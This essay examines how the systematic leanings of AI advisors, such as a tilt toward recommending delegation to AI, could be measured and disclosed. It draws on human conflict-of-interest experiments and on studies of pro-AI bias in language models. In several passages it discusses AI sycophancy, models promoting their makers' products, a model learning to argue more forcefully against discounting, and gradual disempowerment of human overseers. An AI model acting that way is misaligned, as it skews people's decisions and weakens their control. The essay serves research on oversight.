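# Disclosing the systematic tendencies of AI advisors

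## Why a tendency is harder to disclose than a commission

In a conflict-of-interest disclosure, an advisor tells the person being advised what the advisor stands to gain from the advice. Doctors, lawyers, brokers and company directors make these disclosures, often because a law or professional code requires them to. In *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, Erickson (2026) gives the example of a physician who suggests that a patient join a drug trial and who should tell the patient about any financial interest in the drug. The disclosure gives the patient a reason to weigh the advice differently, though the advice itself stays the same.

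People and organisations now also take advice from language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A language model earns no commission, but its recommendations may still tilt one way across many cases, even if nobody intended the tilt or knows about it. Suppose a ministry is deciding whether an AI system, rather than its caseworkers, should make the first decision on housing-benefit claims. It can ask a consultant, who will receive a fee from a software vendor if the ministry signs, or a language model, which gets nothing either way. The consultant's fee can be disclosed in one sentence, but it is much less clear what the ministry should be told about the language model, and by whom.

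Some terms help to keep the two cases apart. The ministry is the *principal*, the person or organisation that receives the advice and makes the decision. The fee is a *stake*, something an advisor gains if the principal follows the advice. A *tendency*, or *lean*, is a systematic departure of an advisor's recommendations from a stated reference point, whatever its cause. The *reference point* can be known outcomes, the judgment of a panel of experts, or a matched case that differs in one detail, such as a human contractor in place of the AI system. If a model recommends the handover in 80 of 100 cases like the ministry's, its *recommendation rate* is 80%, but that rate doesn't establish a lean without a reference point. There is little to disclose if experts would have recommended the handover in 78 of those cases, but a good deal if they would have recommended it in only 50.

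The two tendencies that matter most here are toward recommending *delegation* and *escalation*. Delegation means handing a task, or the right to make a decision, to an AI system, such as when an agency gives it the work of caseworkers. Escalation means choosing the more forceful or faster course in a contest with a rival, such as when a firm answers a competitor's price cut with a deeper one. Bad advice of either kind is hard to undo, because by then the caseworkers will have left or the competitor will have responded.

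### What a disclosure takes for granted

Disclosing the consultant's fee can work because the consultant knows about the fee, the fee has an obvious direction (the vendor pays only if the ministry signs), and the official who hears of it can *discount* the advice, that is, give it less weight because of what she knows about the advisor. Experiments with disclosed commissions give some reason to doubt that people discount well. With an AI advisor's tendency, all three conditions are doubtful even before the question of how well people discount arises.

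The consultant can confirm a commission by looking up the contract. A model's tendency is harder to detect because it exists only across many answers, and the model answering the ministry normally has no record of what it recommended to everyone else. Every sentence of its answer can be accurate even when its recommendations as a whole are skewed.

The same difficulty arises in agency law, the body of rules on people who act for others. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, starts from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of American common law on the subject, under which an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on material facts that the agent "knows" or "should know". Kolt finds it reasonable to expect the same of AI agents, but adds that nobody can yet say what such a system knows, or whether it reports accurately on what it knows. "Should know" looks like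 the more useful half of the rule, because a developer can put the same hundred cases to its model, count the answers, and so discover a tendency that the model itself may be unable to detect.

The direction of a tendency is also hard to know, because no contract states it as one would for a commission. Many people would guess that an AI advisor favours AI, and some tests do show this, but testing was needed to confirm it. A developer that trains its models to be cautious might just as well end up with one that recommends putting a human in charge of everything, including claims that software would settle faster and more fairly. The direction can also vary by field, so that the same advisor favours automation in tax audits but opposes it in benefits.

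The official therefore has little basis for deciding how much to discount the advice. She can imagine how a fee affects a consultant's judgement, and she can hire another consultant who receives no such fee. A model's tendency has no motive behind it from which she could guess its size, so she needs a measurement. A second opinion from a different language model may not help if both models learned from much the same text. Scale makes this worse. Kolt cites Anthony Aguirre and colleagues, who point out that a single trained system can be copied at will and deal with billions of people. If a hundred ministries use the same model, its tendency biases them all in the same direction, whereas the biases of a hundred different consultants would partly cancel out.

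Kolt also observes that incentive rules target the wrong problem in AI agents. The usual problem with human agents is motivation, since they know what would serve the principal but prefer something else, while the problem with AI agents is often competence. A tendency toward delegation is closer to a competence problem, but an unusual one, because a model can have it and still reason well about each case.

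### The developer's stake and the model's lean

A company that sells access to a language model also has an ordinary commercial stake, because it earns more when ministries give more work to AI. The company knows about this stake, its direction is clear, and a line under each answer could disclose it. But that line would be equally true of every answer, including those that advise the ministry to keep its caseworkers, so the official couldn't use it to tell whether a particular answer is skewed, or by how much.

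An AI advisor's tendencies may follow its developer's interests. Many commercial assistants are trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) argues that the developer of such an assistant can have a conflict of loyalty when measures of engagement, retention or satisfaction shape the training. Lange's example is sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. Training signals that users never see instil this habit, and nobody has to order it.

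The tendency could equally come from the model's training text, rather than the developer's stake, if automation enthusiasts wrote much of that text. It can also persist after the stake is gone. A ministry that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers may pay the developer nothing, yet the model will still give the same recommendations.

Existing proposals tend to treat tendencies and commissions as the same thing. Erickson wants conversational agents to disclose conflicts much as physicians do. In one example, a platform that has taken money from payday lenders advises on small-business loans and has to disclose the money. In another, a user asks Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's AI company, about Musk, and Grok reminds the user that it is unlikely to be neutral given who owns it. The platform is disclosing a financial stake, whereas Grok is disclosing a tendency inferred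 from its ownership. The inference may well be right, but it isn't based on measurement and doesn't indicate how strong the tendency is. Erickson's test for when to disclose is limited in the same way. It requires disclosure if a reasonable person would think the agent compromised, given its ownership, financial interests or political incentives, so a tendency with some other origin would never trigger it.

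*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) argues that work on aligning AI with human values has so far ignored conflicts of interest. As evidence, it cites an example from OpenAI's Model Specification, which sets out how the company's models should behave. In the example, a model declines to give information about a competitor's product. Here too the interest behind the behaviour is easy to name, whereas the housing-benefit case has no comparable interest to identify.

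### Who would owe the disclosure

Kolt suggests that AI agents should have a positive duty to inform users of facts that might create a conflict of interest. Erickson imagines an agent putting a notice at the top of its message, and refusing to answer if the conflict is serious enough. Under current law, the software itself cannot bear either duty, because the Restatement treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it. Erickson accepts that in practice the companies that design and deploy the agents would have to meet the standard.

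Lange puts the obligation on the developer. He or she calls a relationship fiduciary when one party has discretion over interests central to another's welfare, the other cannot adequately protect themselves, and the first has undertaken, openly or by implication, to act for them. Developers decide how an assistant behaves, and users cannot inspect the training data or the evaluations, so Lange derives duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour. These duties suit the problem of a tendency because a developer can breach them without harming anyone, so the ministry would not have to prove that it decided wrongly about housing benefit. The duties also fall on the party in control, so whoever sets the training objectives is answerable for them.

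Lange's account might not cover the ministry. Lange developed it for assistants that people use over weeks and months, and the grounds for a duty are much weaker for a tool used in a single session. The account also leaves open who owes what when users run a freely available model themselves, which is the case where advice leans one way though no one has a stake in it.

One of Kolt's suggestions, a rebuttable presumption of disloyalty, would require an AI agent to explain how its actions serve the user, even without a known stake. This helps less with a tendency than it seems to, because the explanation would come from the same system as the advice. A model that leans toward delegation can be expected to produce fluent reasons for delegating.

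### The advisors who are meant to warn us

A slight tilt in advice about benefit claims matters more than it may seem to, because of an argument about how people might lose control of their societies, and because one of the main replies to that argument relies on AI advisors.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that this could happen without any AI system seizing power. Economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well today, they say, partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting and by choosing what to buy. These systems also need human labour and thought to run, which obliges them to look after people. A state funded by taxes, for example, has more reason to educate its citizens than one funded by oil. As AI takes over the work, these systems need people less, and people become less able to steer them. Firms and governments that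 keep people involved are outcompeted by those that don't. Losses of human influence in one area then spread to others, since economic power brings political influence. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is "not sufficient". They picture politicians who still formally decide but increasingly rely on AI for advice on what to legislate.

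Critics have replied that a minister or shareholder with an AI system aligned with them will eventually ask it where a proposed arrangement leads. They expect anyone who learns that they would end up with no control to choose a different arrangement. This doesn't require public spirit, because people who hold power want to keep it. Supporters of this reply allow for some exceptions, including problems that only coordination can solve and advisors that deliberately give bad advice or secretly make no effort.

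An advisor with an unnoticed lean toward delegation does the job it was given, without sabotage or idleness, but recommends the handover somewhat more often than the cases warrant. No single answer is wrong enough to raise an alarm. Under the reply, an AI would also answer the question of how much to entrust to AI, and such a lean does the most damage there.

This does not refute the reply, because a model that recommends delegation in 60 cases where experts would in 50 may still answer correctly when a minister asks whether the government is losing control. Much depends on whether control is lost through one recognisable decision or through thousands of small ones like those in the housing-benefit office. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that it is lost through small ones, the tendency matters, because it affects the small questions. Defenders of the paper also have objections that disclosure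 would not answer: stopping to take advice is slow, rivals who skip it will win, and AI systems will serve institutions rather than the people nominally in charge of them.

It is tempting to answer that the ministry can always ignore the advice. Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, builds a formal model to show why that is poor protection over time. At each step a person acts as the advisor directs with probability ε, and otherwise does what they would have done anyway. Reliance then changes according to

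next ε = (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε),

where η is how far the latest message builds reliance and δ is how fast reliance fades. With η held at 0.1 and δ at 0.02, ε climbs toward 0.83, whatever its starting value below that. Oberman proves that, if the advisor's messages can direct any action the person could take, a higher ε never increases and generally shrinks what the person can guarantee for themselves whatever the advisor says. In one worked example, the best strategy for an advisor rewarded by approval never involves building reliance in sessions of fifteen rounds, and does in sessions of sixteen.

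Oberman's proof concerns the worst an advisor could do, and an ordinary tendency is much milder. The model also deliberately leaves out the possibility that the principal reads the advice and uses it to form a different plan. Discounting the advice is a response of this kind. The result therefore describes a principal on whom disclosure has had no effect, and does not settle whether disclosure could have had one.

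### Four steps

A disclosure changes what the ministry does only if somebody measures the lean against a reference point, somebody reports it, and the official understands the report and decides differently where the lean would have misled her.

Either the model or its developer can report a tendency. A model's report is a *self-report*, which is any statement a model outputs about its own behaviour, accurate or not. A self-report counts as *introspection* only if the model's own internal state causes it. A model trained on a lot of text about biased AI could report a bias toward automation without having one, or have one and describe it correctly by luck. Developers already publish a *system card* with many models, which describes the model's tests and known behaviour, mostly for technical readers. A *tendency label* would be a developer's statement of how the model's recommendations lean,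 written for the people the model advises.

To act on either kind of report, an official needs to know more than that a lean exists. Suppose the model that recommended the handover in 80 of 100 cases, when it was right in only 50, did so in 48 of the 50 good cases and 32 of the 50 bad ones. Its *likelihood ratio*, how much more often it recommends an option when that option is right than when it is wrong, is 96% divided by 64%, or 1.5. A "yes" from this model raises the probability that the handover is right from 50% to 60%. A "no" is right in 18 of 20 cases, or 90%. An official who responds to the label by distrusting everything the model produces will disregard its "no" answers too, even though they are more reliable than its "yes" answers.

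## What happens when human advisors disclose a stake or a leaning

Investors, patients and house buyers have long had to decide how much an advisor's disclosure of a stake or leaning should change their minds. Since the early 2000s, psychologists have run experiments on the effects of such disclosures, mostly with advisors who have a financial stake. One study looked at surgeons who told patients that they leaned toward surgery, and a leaning of this kind is closer to what a language model would have to disclose.

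### A jar of coins

In a standard economic analysis, a principal who learns that an advisor gains from bad advice will rely on the advice less and do better as a result. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) tested this with jars of coins. Cain's dissertation, which has the same title, gives the full set-up and figures.

Of the 147 students who took part, 80 were estimators and 67 were advisors. The estimators guessed how much money each of six jars held after seeing each one for about ten seconds from about three feet away. The advisors examined the jars closely and knew that each held between $10 and $30. For each jar they wrote down a suggested value, which the experimenter passed to a randomly chosen estimator. The jars held $18.16 on average.

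Every estimator earned up to $5 for a guess close to the truth and nothing for a guess more than $5 out. Some advisors were paid on the same scale, so they also wanted the guess to be accurate, and a note on the advice sheet told the estimators so. The other advisors earned more, up to $5.50, the further the guess overshot the true value. About half of their estimators weren't told this, while the rest read a note about it in large bold type directly under the advice. All the advisors also wrote down a private estimate of each jar, earning up to $2 for accuracy, so the researchers could compare what advisors believed with what they told the estimators.

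| Average per jar | Advisor gains from accuracy | Advisor gains from high guesses, undisclosed | Advisor gains from high guesses, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Advisor's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's pay | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
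| Advisor's pay | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

Advisors with an undisclosed stake suggested values $3.32 above their own private estimates. When the stake was disclosed, the gap grew to $7.10. Estimators who knew about the stake moved further from the advice than those who didn't ($7.64 against $5.17), and their guesses ended up slightly higher, but both differences could be due to chance. The clearest change was that their average error rose by about a third. Disclosure also seems to have reduced estimators' earnings and raised advisors' earnings, though both differences fell just short of statistical significance.

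These results are harder to interpret because nearly everyone underestimated the value of the jars, even advisors paid for accuracy, so inflated advice sometimes moved an estimator closer to the truth. The average guess under disclosure, $18.14, was almost exactly right, but individual guesses were further off, some much too high and others much too low. To account for the general underestimation, Cain and colleagues measured the errors again, replacing the true values with the average private estimate of the advisors paid for accuracy. Disclosure still raised the average error, from $4.52 to $6.20.

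Experience didn't help the estimators either. The experimenter announced the true value after each of the last three jars, and estimators earned slightly less on those jars than on the first three. Cain warns against concluding much from so few rounds.

In a second experiment, with 261 participants, Cain tried to make disclosure more likely to work. Estimators guessed the sale prices of four real houses in Pittsburgh, with plenty of information about each, and kept the same advisor throughout. Advisors had to copy out the disclosure by hand. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisors who gained from accuracy suggested about $204,500, those with an undisclosed stake suggested $236,137, and those with a disclosed stake suggested $255,394. This time estimators discounted the advice significantly, and usually in the right direction, but Cain reports that disclosure affected pay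 much as it had with the coins.

### Why the warning fell short

Part of the problem is that people discount advice too little when they know about the advisor's stake. In the coin experiment, estimators who knew about the stake made estimates about $4 further from the advice than estimators whose advisors gained from accuracy, but the advice they received was almost $8 higher. Cain gives several reasons for this. People can't easily tell how strongly a stake has affected a particular advisor. They also tend to think of a conflict of interest as deliberate corruption, so they underestimate the bias of an advisor who seems honest, although research suggests that the bias is more often unconscious. And they find it hard to ignore a number once they have heard it.

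In an experiment by Cain and Moore, 112 students answered factual questions after seeing a suggested answer that was 50% too high or 50% too low. For the population of the United States, then 281 million, the suggestion was 422 million or 141 million. Some students read that the suggestions came from someone who wanted them to answer too high, and others that the person wanted them to answer too low. Others read that the numbers were random. The rest saw a vague notice, modelled on the financial industry's small print, that the source might want to push them one way or another. The students' answers followed the suggestions, and none of the four notices made a significant difference. A notice that gives the direction of a bias may therefore do no more than a vague one.

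Disclosure can also lead advisors to give worse advice, in two ways. An advisor who expects the estimator to discount a suggestion may raise it beforehand to compensate, which Cain and colleagues call *strategic exaggeration*. Or an advisor who would normally feel guilty about misleading someone may feel free to do it once that person has been warned, which they call *moral licensing*. The coin experiment can't separate the two, because both lead to higher suggestions.

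Either response makes even a well-informed correction too small. Suppose an estimator had learned from sessions before disclosure that advisors with this stake exaggerate by $3.32. After disclosure, the exaggeration grew to $7.10, so if she subtracted $3.32 from the advice she then received, her figure would still be $3.78 above what her advisor believed.

### Pressure to go along

The coin experiment kept advisors and estimators anonymous. When advisors meet the people they advise in person, disclosure can also make advice harder to refuse. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) reports six experiments with pairs of strangers, many recruited from the street in Pittsburgh. One person in each pair chose between two die rolls, each of which could win small prizes such as vouchers and chocolate bars. Roll A had clearly better prizes, and 98% of people in a pre-test preferred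 it. The other person, the advisor, recommended a roll, and most advisors won a prize only if the chooser took roll B.

In all but the last experiment, choosers could see the full list of prizes, so they could judge the advice themselves. When advisors had no stake, 93% of choosers took the better roll. When advisors had a stake and didn't mention it, 42% took the worse one. When advisors disclosed the stake in writing, 76% did. Choosers who received a disclosure trusted the advice less, liked the advisor slightly less, and were less pleased with what they chose. They also felt more uncomfortable turning the advisor down and more obliged to help. Sah and colleagues conclude that the disclosure worked as a request for a favour, which choosers granted reluctantly.

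The later experiments varied the circumstances. The table gives the share of choosers who took the worse roll when the advisor had a stake.

| Version of the experiment | No disclosure | Disclosure by the advisor | Disclosure by an outside source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 76% | not tested |
| Larger prizes | 30% | 75% | not tested |
| Advisor or outside source | not tested | 75% | 53% |
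| Advisor's awareness varied | not tested | 77% | 60% if the advisor knew of it, 43% if not |
| Choice in private | 12% | 42% | not tested |
| Choice before the advisor, then a private second choice | 21%, unchanged | 71%, then 41% | not tested |
| One prize known only to the advisor | 55% | 82% | not tested |

Outside disclosure came as a note in the chooser's own instructions. It lowered trust about as much as the advisor's own disclosure did but created less pressure, especially if choosers believed that the advisor didn't know about the note. That is encouraging for a tendency label, which the model wouldn't deliver itself. But the experiments with outside disclosure had no comparison group without disclosure. The 43% and 53% are close to the 42% who took the worse roll without disclosure in the original version, which had slightly different prizes. Outside disclosure seems to have avoided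 the harm of the advisor's own disclosure, but there is no evidence that it protected anyone.

Privacy also helped but didn't solve the problem. Many choosers who had given in while the advisor watched changed their minds once the advisor had left. But among people who chose in private from the start, disclosure raised the share taking the worse roll from 12% to 42%. They knew the advisor would find out a few days later, when a voucher did or didn't arrive by email.

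The same experiments give the best evidence for moral licensing. Disclosure didn't make advisors significantly more likely to recommend the worse roll, perhaps because most of them recommended it anyway. But advisors whose chooser had followed that recommendation could then privately pick either roll for themselves. In the original version, 62% of those who had disclosed their stake took the better roll, compared with 33% of those who hadn't, who may have been trying to convince themselves that their advice was sound. Strategic exaggeration can't explain this difference, because the choosers had already decided. With larger prizes, though, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance.

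*Insinuation Anxiety* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2018) describes another source of pressure. Normally a patient can turn down a drug trial without implying anything about the doctor, but once the doctor has disclosed a conflict of interest, a refusal may look like an accusation. Across four experiments, people worried that rejecting the advice would signal distrust, whether or not the conflict was financial.

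Outside disclosure also happened on a national scale when the United States began publishing what drug and device companies pay doctors. *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians* compared most of the country with three states that had their own disclosure laws. Publication was associated with a fall of 0.35 points in trust in the medical profession, on a scale where the average had been about 15. Respondents trusted their own doctor more than doctors in general, at 20.5 points against 15.4. Publishing payments across the profession may therefore have little effect on how patients take advice from their own doctor.

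### When disclosure has done better

Other experiments have had better results. Sah and colleagues cite Bryan Church and Xi Kuang (2009), who found that disclosure can reduce the bias in advice if sanctions are available, and that conflicts do less harm if people can easily reject advice. They also cite Christopher Koch and Carsten Schmidt (2010), who found an improvement when the same two people deal with each other repeatedly and the advisor has a reputation to protect. Cain's house-price experiment also kept pairs together, but disclosure made the advice worse. Its four rounds may have been too few for reputation to matter, or reputation may matter only if the principal can take business elsewhere.

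Disclosure might also change what advisors do before they give any advice. If clients leave advisors who disclose conflicts, advisors have a reason to give up the conflicts, and Sah and colleagues expect many to do so if clients can easily compare several opinions. Cain points to a less welcome reaction, in which advisors keep the conflict but go to some expense to avoid the technical conditions that trigger a disclosure.

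The advisors in these experiments were also mostly students and passers-by, with no professional code to follow. A doctor who has to disclose a conflict might be reminded of her duty to the patient and advise more carefully, which is the opposite of moral licensing. Which reaction is stronger probably depends on the profession and on whether the disclosure rule is presented as a duty to the patient or as routine paperwork.

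A larger difficulty is that the laboratory advisors knew their advice was wrong. Those in the coin experiment thought a jar held about $17 and told the estimator $24. Disclosure should work best in those conditions, because the suspicion it arouses is correct. Advisors who sincerely believe their biased advice are harder to guard against. The principal looks for signs of bad faith, finds none, and concludes that the disclosure doesn't apply to this advisor. If people discount too little even when the advisor is plainly lying, there is no reason to expect better when the bias is unintended, as it would be in a model with a tendency but no stake.

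### Surgeons who lean toward surgery

Prostate cancer specialists tend to sincerely prefer the treatment they provide. Early, localised cancer can be managed by surgery, radiation or regular monitoring, which are about equally effective. According to the University of Utah's *When doctors admit bias patients are more likely trust them* (2016), one survey found that 79% of surgeons would choose surgery if they had the disease, while 92% of radiation oncologists would choose radiation. Doctors earn no fee for their own treatment, so these preferences reflect a leaning rather than a stake.

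Patients may not notice such a leaning if nobody mentions it. *A simple technique to identify key recruitment issues in randomised controlled trials* describes consultations in which specialists subtly favoured surgery over chemotherapy and radiotherapy. Afterwards, patients generally said that neither specialist had a preference, but the patients' views reflected the bias, and they tended to repeat the specialists' language. One said that with surgery "you're physically cutting it out".

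In *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016) analysed recorded consultations between surgeons and 219 men with localised prostate cancer at four US veterans' hospitals. In 35 consultations, the surgeon acknowledged a bias toward surgery. Of those 35 patients, 25 (71%) had surgery, compared with 47 of the 184 (26%) who heard no such disclosure. The two groups had not differed significantly in their preference for surgery before the consultation.

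In the raw counts, patients who heard the disclosure were 2.8 times as likely to have surgery. *Disclosure of Specialty Bias Shown to Impact Treatment Outcomes* (2016), a medical news report from health-1newsworld, gives a figure of 2.07 (95% confidence interval 1.47 to 2.92). The report doesn't explain the difference, but the lower figure is probably adjusted for other patient characteristics. The University of Utah states that the link remained significant after the researchers adjusted for demographics, cancer stage and how much patients wanted to share in the decision.

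Even the adjusted figure can't show that disclosure caused the extra operations. Surgeons chose when to mention their bias, and may have done so when a patient seemed well suited to surgery or became more interested in it during the conversation. The surgeons who disclosed also recommended surgery more strongly, so the recordings can't separate the effect of disclosure from that of the stronger recommendation. The group of 35 is also small.

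The surgeons' stronger recommendations look much like strategic exaggeration, though the surgeons were trying to be honest. Marginal Revolution's *The Paradox of Disclosure* (2016) quotes Sah's suggestion that they may have wanted to compensate because they expected patients to discount their advice. Surgeons also recommended surgery more strongly when they mentioned the option of seeing another kind of specialist, which fits this explanation because that too could lose them the patient's agreement. Moral licensing would fit less well, because a surgeon who sincerely believes in surgery has nothing to feel guilty about.

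To isolate how patients respond to the disclosure, the researchers showed videos to 447 men who had never had prostate cancer. An actor playing a surgeon described surgery and radiation, and about half the men, chosen at random, saw a version with one added sentence: "Remember, I am a surgeon, so I know more about surgery than radiation." Surgery was chosen by 74% of the men who heard that sentence and about 64% of those who didn't. This gap of ten percentage points is much smaller than the 46-point gap in the hospitals. The rest presumably came from the surgeons' stronger push for surgery, their choice of whom to tell, and the differences between a real consultation and a video.

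The men in the experiment understood the disclosure, at least in part. Of those who heard it, 66% thought the surgeon was likely to be biased, compared with 40% of those who didn't. But they also trusted him slightly more (5.65 versus 5.44 on a seven-point scale) and were no more likely to plan a visit to a radiation specialist. In terms of the four steps of a disclosure, the patients received the report and understood its meaning, but their decisions shifted in the wrong direction.

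The wording may explain some of this. The added sentence came from real consultations, and it conveys knowledge of surgery as well as bias, so a patient could reasonably conclude that this surgeon is the right person to ask about operations. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found a similar effect with bloggers. Readers trusted the bloggers' expertise more and found them more persuasive when they disclosed a conflict of interest, but the effect weakened when readers stopped to think about what the disclosure meant. It would be useful to know how patients respond to a plainer statement, such as "surgeons recommend surgery more often than other specialists do for patients like you", or to the same information from someone other than the surgeon. In an interview, *Patients More Likely to Trust Physicians Who Disclose Bias* (2016), Sah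 named disclosure from another source as a question for future research.

### Which mechanisms could operate in a language model

All the advisors in these experiments were human, so applying the results to language models is an inference. The mechanisms depend on different things about the advisor, and some of these may not be true of a language model.

People can discount advice too little even when the advisor does nothing to cause it. If a suggested answer sways people who believe it is random, a model's recommendation to hand over the benefit claims will probably sway an official who has read that the model leans that way. Separate experiments test how people actually respond to warnings about biased AI.

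An advisor exaggerates strategically only if it expects its advice to be discounted and wants that advice to prevail. A language model could imitate this without having either motive, since its training text includes many people who admit a bias and then argue harder. It could also learn to exaggerate if its training rewards accepted advice. Suppose every answer carries a label about the model's lean toward automation, and officials who have read the label accept 40% of mildly worded recommendations but 55% of forceful ones. Training that rewards acceptance will favour the forceful wording, even if nobody intended this and the model doesn't predict anyone's reaction. The risk is smaller if the developer doesn't train on acceptance. Showing the label only on the official's screen, and not in the text the model processes, also prevents the model from reacting to it within a conversation.

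A developer could check whether the label strengthens the model's lean by giving the model the same hundred benefit cases with and without the label in its instructions. If the model recommends the handover in 80 cases without the label and 88 with it, the label understates the lean, and an official who relies on it will correct too little, like the estimator who subtracts $3.32. The check also has to compare how strongly the model words its advice. The surgeons who disclosed their bias recommended surgery more strongly, and a model could do the same while recommending the handover in the same 80 cases.

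Moral licensing, in the strict sense, requires an advisor with a conscience, and it isn't clear that a language model has one. Training could still produce similar behavior. If the people who rate a model's answers penalize one-sided advice less when it comes with a caveat about bias, the model will learn to add the caveat and keep the advice one-sided. The developer's staff are as capable of moral licensing as anyone, and they may feel less need to reduce the model's leaning once they have published a label disclosing it.

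The pressure to comply should mostly disappear with a language model, because it gains nothing from the official's agreement and the official can reject its advice without awkwardness. But the people around the model could bring the pressure back. If the head of the ministry's technology department chose the system and is in the meeting, rejecting its advice may feel like implied criticism of him. The remedies that worked for the die-rolls would be easy to apply here. The label can come from outside the conversation, and the official can decide later and alone.

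The expertise effect is the side effect of human advisors' disclosures most likely to carry over to AI advisors, since it depends only on how the disclosure sounds. A model that describes its own bias fluently may well impress an official, and a sentence such as "as an AI system, I'm more familiar with automated solutions" invites her to infer expertise, as the surgeon's disclosure does. She has less reason to take the disclosure as a sign of expertise if it states how often the model recommends the handover when experts would not.

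## How a lean toward delegation or escalation can be measured

Before anyone can tell the official how far the model leans, somebody has to work out the number. The arithmetic is a subtraction:

lean = the model's recommendation rate − the reference rate on the same cases.

The housing-benefit model recommended the handover in 80 of 100 cases, but the handover was right in only 50, so the model's lean toward delegation is 30 percentage points. A negative figure would mean a lean toward keeping the caseworkers. The same formula can measure a lean toward escalation.

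The model in this example wrongly recommended the handover in 32 cases and wrongly opposed it in 2. Its lean is the difference between those two counts, which is not the same as its error rate. A model that made 20 mistakes in each direction would have no lean, even though it would be wrong in 40 cases out of 100.

### What to compare the model with

Known outcomes are the strongest reference point because they show whether advice is mistaken and not merely unusual. In *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, Dubash and Friedler (2026) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to rank their own makers' products and competing ones, and compared the rankings with the products' scores on performance tests. The models placed their own makers' products 0.2 positions higher than the scores justified. Researchers can also build cases with a known answer. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent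 Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) showed models ten predictions from a human and ten from an algorithm, along with the true results, before asking them to bet on either the human or the algorithm.

A ministry rarely has outcomes like these. If it hands over the claims, it learns how well the software decides them, but not how well its caseworkers would have done. It could have the software and the caseworkers decide the same claims for a few months and compare the results. This kind of trial isn't possible for some decisions, such as whether to threaten a rival state with force.

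Experts can judge cases that have no known outcome. Comparing a model with them shows how far it departs from professional opinion, but not who is right. Experts may have leans of their own, as the prostate cancer specialists did, and caseworkers have a stake in whether software replaces them. An average can also hide how much the experts disagree. The reference rate is 50% if the panel splits evenly on every case, but also if it unanimously favours the handover in half the cases and unanimously opposes it in the rest. A model that recommends the handover in 80% of cases contradicts the unanimous panel in at least 30% of cases, whereas a panel that always splits has no consensus to contradict.

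Testing with matched cases requires neither outcome data nor experts. The tester writes each case twice and changes one feature, such as whether the work would go to an AI system or to a human contractor with the same price and error rate, then compares the model's recommendations on the two versions. If the model recommends the AI system in 80% of cases and the contractor in 65%, the swap accounts for 15 percentage points. But the test can't show whether either rate is sensible, and a model that recommends outsourcing everything, to people and software alike, would show no difference. A difference also isn't necessarily a bias, because the swapped feature may be one that ought to matter, as when a ministry reasonably prefers a contractor because it can take one to court.

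### When AI tops the list

*Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models* (Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus, 2026) reports three experiments on the same 11 models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. In one, each model answered 100 questions about investments, fields of study, careers and start-ups, such as "What are the top 5 skills to learn right now?" Each answer was a ranked list of five recommendations.

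AI appeared in 75.18% of the lists, and its average position when it appeared was 1.23, so it usually came first. The rate was about 99% for both study and start-ups, 61% for careers and 41% for investments. Trabelsi and colleagues call this prominence rather than bias, because no authority can say how often AI ought to appear in such a list. They have the formula's recommendation rate but no reference rate, and AI may well belong on most lists of promising software ideas. The wording of the questions probably raised the figure too. Every question asked for the top, best or most promising options at the moment, and they cite other work showing that such wording makes models recommend AI more often.

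For their second experiment, Trabelsi and colleagues chose a question with recorded answers. The US Department of Labor publishes employers' applications to hire skilled foreign workers, and each includes the job's prevailing wage, the standard pay for that kind of work in that area. The researchers took 1,002 jobs with AI-related titles and 1,002 without, matched by year, occupation, state, industry and wage level. The models overestimated the pay for AI jobs by 11.03% on average and for the other jobs by 3.51%. All 11 models overestimated pay more for AI jobs than for the others, and the gap ranged from 4.6 to 18.9 percentage points.

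Trabelsi and colleagues then isolated the effect of the title with 495 pairs, each with one AI job and one other job. They showed the models each job's details under both titles, so that only the title changed. The AI title raised the predicted salary by 10.17%. Real pay differences account for part of that increase, because the AI jobs paid 2.66% more than their matched counterparts in the official records. The models therefore added roughly 7% more for the title than the records support (1.1017 / 1.0266 ≈ 1.073).

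That excess depends on the prevailing wage being a fair reference point. The prevailing wage is an official benchmark, not the employer's actual salary, so it could miss part of the premium that employers pay for AI skills. The matching also held the wage level constant, but the models weren't given that level and may have inferred from an AI title that the job was more senior. Some of the 7% may therefore reflect a reasonable inference.

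The last experiment used a different kind of record and gave a similar result. Models estimated how many degrees and certificates particular college programmes awarded in a year. Relative to the true counts, their estimates were 28% higher for AI programmes than for matched programmes in neighbouring computing fields. The gap remained when AI programmes were compared with computer science alone, so the models probably aren't just overrating everything to do with technology.

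None of this measures whether a model advises delegating authority. A model could overestimate what an AI engineer earns and still tell the ministry to keep its caseworkers. Evidence from business strategy suggests that this combination can occur. In *Researchers Asked LLMs for Strategic Advice. They Got "Trendslop" in Return*, Romasanta, Thomas and Levina (2026) put seven common strategic choices to several models. The models mostly favoured augmentation, in which technology supports workers, over automation, in which it replaces them. Enthusiasm for AI and a preference for augmentation are both fashionable among managers, and a model could learn both from the same business writing.

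Romasanta and colleagues also had no correct rate to compare against, but they could vary the company asking for advice. Levina (2026), introducing the article on her university's website, describes thousands of simulations in which the models almost always chose the same fashionable strategies, regardless of context. If the right strategy differs between companies, an advisor that recommends the same one to all of them must be wrong for some, though the test can't show which ones.

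### Choosing between a human and an AI worker

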